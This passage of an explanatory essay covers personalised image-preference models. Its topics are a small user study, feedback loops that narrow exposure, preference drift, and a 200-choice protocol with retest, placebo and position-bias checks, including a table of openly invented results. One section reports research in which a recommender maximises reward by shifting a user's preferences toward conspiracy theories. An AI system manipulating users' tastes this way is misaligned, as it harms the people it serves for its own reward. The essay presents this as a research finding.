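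Six people then compared the pictures in pairs without knowing how the system had made each one. They saw pictures optimised for themselves, for the other five people and for the two general models, as well as the unoptimised originals. The study covered 18 prompts and 7,650 comparisons. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and reported the scores on the Elo scale used in chess. The percentages in the last column follow from those scores.

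| What the system optimised | Score | Would beat the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA's score for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA's score for someone else | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (the original picture) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3's score | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align's score | 922 | 37% |

A picture optimised for the viewer would beat one optimised for someone else about 54% of the time. That advantage is small, though it accounts for more than half of PAMELA's gain over the original picture. The researchers report that both kinds of PAMELA picture clearly beat the original, but they don't claim a clear difference between the two. With six people, one or two could account for most of that difference. All six were also in PAMELA's training data, so the study doesn't show that steering works for a new user with 15 ratings.

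HPSv3 was only two percentage points less accurate than PAMELA at predicting new people's preferences, yet optimising for it produced worse pictures than leaving the prompt unchanged. One likely reason is that PAMELA had learned from pictures by the same family of generators as the candidates, so it made fewer large errors on them.

The researchers also ran the optimisation twice for some people and got similar pictures each time. One prompt asked for raw concrete walls with fig trees, and both runs for one user put the scene in a mystical forest. The researchers take this as a sign of stable personal taste, but a consistent error in the model would also produce similar pictures each time.

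Bai and colleagues report a larger gain for their own system, whose pictures beat the unpersonalised ones in 63.0% of comparisons. However, GPT-5.5 made the comparisons, using a profile it had written from each user's past choices, and the users never saw the pictures.

### Pairs that stop teaching

A system that uses a learned taste to generate pictures usually keeps learning from choices between those pictures. If the woman's profile gives soft light a high weight, nearly all the new pictures will have soft light, so the system will learn almost nothing from her choices about whether she likes it.

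The new pairs also leave out whatever the early profile underrated. Suppose she would love ink drawings, but her first forty pairs included only two drawings, both clumsy, and she rejected them. The system gives drawings a low score and stops making them, so she has no chance to correct the score. If it had overrated drawings, it would have shown her more of them and she could have rejected them.

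A careful Bayesian model would at least remain uncertain about drawings, but other models may not, such as the encoder that lowers its stated uncertainty after every choice, whatever the choice shows. Testing the model on held-back pairs won't reveal the gap either if none include drawings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with films and products in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. People mostly rate what a recommender has shown them, so its accuracy on those ratings can be a poor guide to its accuracy on everything else.

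Options can also narrow before any feedback loop starts. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful items language models included in their answers. Giving GPT-5.4 a profile of the user reduced its score from 87.4 to 34.2, and the scores of the three other models tested also fell by more than a third.

Evidence about the loop comes mainly from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each simulated person's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) found that newer recommenders preserved more variety between categories, but all of them still concentrated exposure on fewer items. Because the users were simulated, these studies are better evidence about recommenders than about people.

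People's own choices may add to the narrowing. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) proposes that people shown several generated designs form an impression of the average and tend to choose designs near it. If so, they could pass over the unusual picture that the system would have learned the most from.

### When the taste moves towards the model

So far her taste has stayed the same, however well the system learned it. But the system decides what she sees, and seeing more of something can change how much she likes it, as Cutting's lecture experiment suggests. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this as a loop in which people's choices shape the next version of a generator, and their preferences then drift towards its typical output.

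A wrong estimate can become accurate if the system changes the person's taste. Suppose the woman's real weight on fog is 0.2, but the model estimates it as 1. When one picture has a point more fog than another, the model predicts that she will choose it 73% of the time, but she actually chooses it 55% of the time. Suppose also that the system keeps showing her foggy pictures, and that each week her weight moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1. She picks the foggier picture 67% of the time after ten weeks and 71% after twenty. Anyone who first checked the unchanged estimate at that point would conclude that it had been about right from the start.

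This depends on how her taste is assumed to change. If she gets bored with fog, as people in one experiment got tired of Kinkade's paintings, her choices will move away from the prediction and expose the error. Many personal reward models don't account for change. *PAFO* (2026), a method for fitting them, lists its assumption that preferences are fairly stable as a limitation.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what a system should optimise when it can change what people want. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. If the system's reward depends on Bob's preferences at each moment, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total reward by changing Bob's preferences.

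Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids that, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, the best strategy is to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the woman's profile after every session carries something like the first risk, and fitting it once and using it for years risks lock-in.

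A system that optimises only her next choice is not rewarded for changing what she likes next month, so it has less incentive to change her taste deliberately, though it can still do so as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

Measured effects on real people are harder to interpret. Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating that people saw before trying an item. People's ratings then moved in the same direction. They may have anchored on the number without liking the item any more or less. Image generators also don't normally show users a predicted score.

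*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with promoted celebrity content. Among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of this content, its share of later recommendations rose by a relative 1.1% to 1.7%. The researchers conclude that the recommender had learned from users' responses and matched users better, and they argue that habit does not explain the rise. A feed can therefore change after exposure because the system has discovered an existing taste, although from the outside it looks much as if the system had created one.

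### Distorted or developed

Suppose that after a year with the system she loves foggy pictures. One could say the system distorted her taste, because it showed her fog on the basis of a mistaken estimate, and if the first forty pairs had been different, she might have come to love deserts. But one could reply that all tastes depend on what people happen to see. Without the system, gallery owners and advertisers would have shaped hers, with no more concern for who she was at the start. The design student who learned to see why a chair looks clumsy was also changed by what others put in front of her.

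Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have changed without the system. They don't treat that alternative as ideal, and they point out that a different story about the same numbers can make Bob's conversion seem desirable. Their proposed standard allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would judge the outcome at least as good as having no system. The woman's new love of fog meets this standard if her earlier self wouldn't have minded it, but not if that self would have been dismayed to lose interest in crowded markets. In Bob's case, the system can meet the standard only by doing nothing.

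Some of the disagreement is about facts. An experimenter could randomly give some users pictures chosen using their profiles and others a broad mix. If only the first group's tastes move towards their profiles, the system caused the change. The experimenter could then check whether her new liking extends to foggy paintings and photographs from elsewhere, and whether she now tells good ones from bad ones more consistently. A liking based only on familiarity should do little for her judgement and should fade after a few months of seeing other things. If the liking lasts, spreads and comes with finer distinctions, it can reasonably be called a developed taste, even if it began with an error.

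None of the studies above included such a test, and a clear result might not settle the argument. If the experimenter showed half the users fog and the other half deserts, and both groups became lasting and discerning admirers of what they had seen, their tastes would be both developed and arbitrary.

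## How to measure one person's taste and check the result

Before a company makes pictures from the woman's profile, it should find out whether the profile predicts her choices and whether she would make the same choices again. About 200 choices are enough to attempt both checks, but the company should use fewer than half of them to build the profile.

### Two hundred choices in five days

Suppose she makes 40 choices a day for five days. In the studies of paintings, people took about 3 to 11 seconds per choice, so each session should last two to seven minutes and shouldn't tire her much.

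| What she sees | Choices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 80 | Fitting the model |
| 40 test pairs, each shown on two days | 80 | Testing the model and her consistency |
| 6 reference pairs, shown every day | 30 | Detecting lapses and drift |
| 10 placebo pairs | 10 | Detecting position bias and false preferences |

The program shuffles the pairs and puts each picture on the left or right at random, so that a habit of choosing one side doesn't favour any picture.

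The analyst draws the test pairs at random before fitting anything, and uses their pictures nowhere else. Otherwise a model could score well by memorizing particular pictures. The analyst shows each test pair again the next day with the sides swapped, so someone who always clicks on the left will contradict herself every time. Pfefferle and colleagues took the same precaution with monkeys, repeating each choice between two drinks with the bottles switched. Using the same 40 pairs to measure the person's retest agreement and the model's accuracy also makes the two tests equally difficult.

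Two of the reference pairs have an obvious winner, such as a sharp photograph beside a badly blurred copy. The other four each compare a foggy picture with a clear one, so they can show a change in how much she likes fog but not in other preferences, such as how much she likes portraits. She will probably remember some of these pairs on the fifth day, which could hide a small change in her taste.

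In a taste test, a placebo pair can be two cups of the same juice, because the taster can't tell that they're the same. On a screen, anyone can see that two pictures side by side are identical, so the pictures in a placebo pair should differ by something too slight to notice, such as a crop that starts a few pixels further left.

She can always answer "no preference", but she then has to click the picture she would pick if she had to choose. Every pair therefore produces a choice, so the analyst doesn't have to decide later whether a tie counts as a contradiction. The extra click may discourage her from using the button, but that seems a minor drawback. Telling her that her answers will decide which pictures she gets also helps. The theory in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) predicts that people lapse less when more depends on their answers.

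If the company only wants to rank a fixed set of pictures, the set has to be small. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of pairwise choices and concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison involves two items, so 80 training pairs would cover 16 pictures. But their data came from groups of judges, and one person may need more comparisons. To predict choices between new pictures, the analyst should instead use many different pictures and estimate weights on their features.

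### One model with all the corrections

The chance that she picks the picture on the left is

P(left) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × σ(u(left) − u(right) + b)

Here u is a picture's liking score, b is the position term, λ is the lapse rate, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose she likes one picture one point more than the other, leans towards the left with b = 0.4, and lapses on 4% of pairs. She will pick the better-liked picture 79% of the time when it is on the left and 64% when it is on the right. Without lapses or bias, she would pick it 73% of the time on either side.

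The score for picture x in session s has a general part and a personal part:

u_s(x) = general score of x + w_s · φ(x)

As before, φ(x) lists the picture's features, and w_s is her list of weights in session s. Each session's weights equal the previous session's plus a change, and a penalty keeps both the weights and the changes small. With all the weights at zero, this model is the same as the general model, so comparing the two on the test pairs shows what the personal weights add.

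We estimate b from the swapped pairs, as in the cola example. Leaving b out can distort the rest of the fitted curve, as *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) illustrates with simulated choices between two locations. The reference pairs show changes between sessions. We estimate the weights from the training pairs, but Shen and colleagues prove that no number of choices gives direct information about a combination of features that never differs between the two options in a pair.

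The obvious pairs are meant to measure λ, but ten answers are far too few, so it is better to assume that λ is small. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of how people perceive images, kept it between 0 and 6%, following earlier advice from Wichmann and Hill. If the model puts one picture 5 points ahead and she clicks on the other, that click has a probability of 0.7% without a lapse term and 2.6% with λ at 4%. Even a rough value of λ therefore reduces how much one slip can shrink a real gap in the scores.

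Two hundred choices leave several other things unsettled:

- Five weights over five sessions make 25 numbers, so the analyst can't tell which weights have drifted, except perhaps the one for fog.
- A side habit that drifts slowly looks much like a habit of reacting to the previous choice. In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022), a simulated decision-maker seemed to respond to its last result although it ignored it completely. The analyst should keep b constant and rely on the random sides.
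- Nobody can establish a real loop from two answers per pair.
- If she consistently picks the picture that looks more skilful instead of the one she likes, she will pass every check.

### Choosing pairs that teach more

The training pairs don't have to be random. The information a choice gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that she picks the better-liked picture. A choice is most informative when she is equally likely to pick either picture.

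| Gap in liking score | Picks the better-liked picture | Information, compared with a tie | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 89% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% | 70% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% | 86% |

Active selection saves comparisons by skipping pairs whose outcome the model can already predict. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the method suitable only when differences are small enough for people's answers to vary.

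A near-tie isn't always informative about her weights. Two almost identical harbours are a near-tie, but since their features hardly differ, her choice is little evidence of what she likes. The foggy station full of commuters and the empty desert may also be a near-tie for the model, but that choice distinguished the woman's taste from her brother's. For a single weight, the information is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature, so the best pairs have an uncertain outcome and a large difference in that feature.

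Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing which pairs to show. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) picks the pairs expected to give the most information about the whole scale, and saves computing time by evaluating only the most promising ones. The best rule depends on how noisy the answers are. In simulations, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found that picking the most uncertain pair recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*). At the highest noise levels, picking the pair expected to spread the scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty worked better. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices did little harm to the ranking. This is reassuring about occasional careless clicks, but it doesn't apply to someone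 who keeps clicking on the same side.

The last column of the table shows why the analyst shouldn't measure retest agreement on actively chosen pairs. On pairs with a gap of 0.7, even someone with a perfectly stable scale will repeat only 56% of her choices. Active selection therefore makes her look less consistent than she is. It can also inflate another statistic, making her scores look more reliable than they are.

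### How schools got reliability wrong

School assessment found this second problem the hard way. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a British project in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios two at a time. After a few opening rounds, an algorithm paired portfolios with similar scores, aiming for odds of about 2 to 1. The judges compared less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. That figure was the scale separation reliability:

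reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

Scale separation reliability is high when the scores are spread out and the model estimates each one precisely. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can exceed 0.8 with adaptive pairing even when the data are random.

Suppose the judges decide by tossing coins. After four rounds, about one portfolio in sixteen will have won every time by luck. If pairing is random, such a portfolio then meets average opponents, wins about half its comparisons, and its score falls back towards the average. If pairing is adaptive, it meets other lucky winners. It still wins about half, but its score stays high because its opponents' scores are high too. The scores therefore stay spread out, and the formula counts that spread as real differences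 between portfolios.

Real judges can produce a similar gap between reported and actual reliability. Kimbell describes a study of essays in which the reported reliability was 0.95, but the rankings from two separate groups of judges correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Kinnear and colleagues found an average reported reliability of 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions within the same range of comparisons per item.

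The algorithm's developers responded by requiring a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired items and at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble. His doubt is reasonable, because with a standard deviation of 1.9, which he considered realistic for the scores, random pairs already give about 50% of the maximum information on average, compared with 60% for pairs exactly 1.5 points apart and 28% for pairs 2.5 apart. Adaptive pairing has a clearer advantage when the items vary enormously in quality, because most random pairs then have an obvious winner.

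For the woman, a reasonable compromise is to use random training pairs on the first day and mostly active ones afterwards, with perhaps one in five still random. Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on some random exploration to guarantee that their scores approach the right values in the long run. Random pairs would also give her another look at ink drawings if she happened to see two bad ones early. The test pairs stay random throughout, and the analyst ignores any reliability figure calculated from active pairs.

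### Four invented results

The numbers below are invented, but each column is a result that an analyst might plausibly get.

| Result | The woman | Her brother | Her cousin | Her friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture chosen on both days | 31 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Left picture chosen | 104 of 200 | 97 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 138 of 200 |
| "No preference" on placebo pairs | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
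| Obvious pairs right | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Foggy picture chosen, first two days | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Foggy picture chosen, last two days | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Personal model right on test pairs | 65 of 80 | 59 of 80 | 50 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| General model right on test pairs | 47 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 49 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| Verdict | Trust | Simplify | Discard and repeat | Discard |

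The woman made the same choice again on 78% of the 40 retest pairs. By the earlier formulas, the best possible accuracy on her test pairs is between 78% and 87%, and her personal model reached 81%. Because the retest was so small, the 78% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so we can't conclude much from the remaining gap between the model's accuracy and the best possible accuracy.

The market researcher Moody estimates how many people were guessing in a repeated taste test by doubling the number who switched, because half of the guessers will repeat their first answer by luck. If 80 of 250 people change their preference, about 160 were guessing. By the same rule, the woman's nine switches imply that she guessed on 18 pairs and had a settled preference on the other 22, which is the case that gives the lower limit of 78%. Moody warns that people may also switch deliberately to even out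 their answers. He recommends dropping inconsistent people before testing which product wins, and reports that this revealed 13 extra significant differences in 119 tests. Dropping the woman's inconsistent pairs, however, would remove the hard ones and make her model look more accurate than it is.

Only the pairs where the two models disagree affect the comparison with the general model. Of these 16 pairs, she chose the personal model's pick both times on 11, the general model's pick both times on 2, and switched on 3. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The personal model's advantage of 22 percentage points is much larger than the gains of 2 to 8 points in the studies of real people, so her taste would have to be unusual.

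Her brother is just as consistent, but his personal model is no better than the general one. Both are right less than 75% of the time, and his retest agreement suggests that at least 80% should be possible. He may have a stable taste that these features don't capture. The analyst should cut his personal weights to one or two, or use the general model until better features are available. Asking him to explain some of his choices might suggest what is missing.

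Forty test pairs are also too few to rule out a modest gain for him. If the two models disagreed on 30% of pairs, the analyst would need about 360 random pairs to detect an 8-point gain reliably. About 110 would be enough if she showed him only pairs on which the models disagree. She could use those pairs to compare the models fairly, but not to measure either one's overall accuracy.

Her cousin would pass a test that checked only consistency, since someone tossing a coin would repeat 26 or more of the 40 choices only 4% of the time. But he chose fog almost every time at first and hardly ever at the end. A taste for fog rarely reverses in five days, so he may have started judging by something else, such as realism. The model allows only slow changes, so it would average the two standards. The analyst should ask him what changed, discard the profile and repeat the measurement later. With so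 few reference pairs, the analyst would have missed a smaller change.

Her friend has no usable profile. Someone who ignored the pictures and clicked on the left 69% of the time would choose the same picture twice in 43% of swapped pairs, the same rate as the friend. The position term can't make these answers usable, because once it accounts for the side habit, no sign of a preference remains. The placebo pairs also suggest that the profile is unusable, but they wouldn't be enough on their own, since many careful tasters also state preferences between identical samples.

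The analyst should settle these rules before seeing any results. If she tries ten versions of the model on the same test pairs and keeps the best, its accuracy will look better than it is.

### What the checks cost

The checks take up 120 of the 200 choices, or between 6 and 21 minutes of the woman's time, leaving 80 to train the model. With 200 training choices, the typical error in her weights would be about a third smaller. By a rough calculation, this would raise accuracy for someone as consistent as she is by about one percentage point with five weights and two with ten. Once a model passes, the analyst can recover most of that loss by refitting it to all the choices except the placebo pairs.

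In the invented results, the checks stopped the company from using three profiles that would not have helped. Without the checks, the company would have had a profile for all four people and could not have told from the fitted weights that only the woman's was worth using.

Few customers will make 200 choices, so a company could run the full procedure on a few hundred volunteers to learn whether its method works. For everyone else, it can randomise the sides and hold back a few random pairs for testing. If someone will make only 100 choices, the company should cut the placebo pairs first, because the swapped pairs already reveal a habit of choosing one side. It can also cut the reference pairs if she makes all her choices in one sitting. That leaves 60 training pairs and 20 test pairs shown twice, which is enough to identify someone like the friend but not to confirm a modest improvement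 over the general model.
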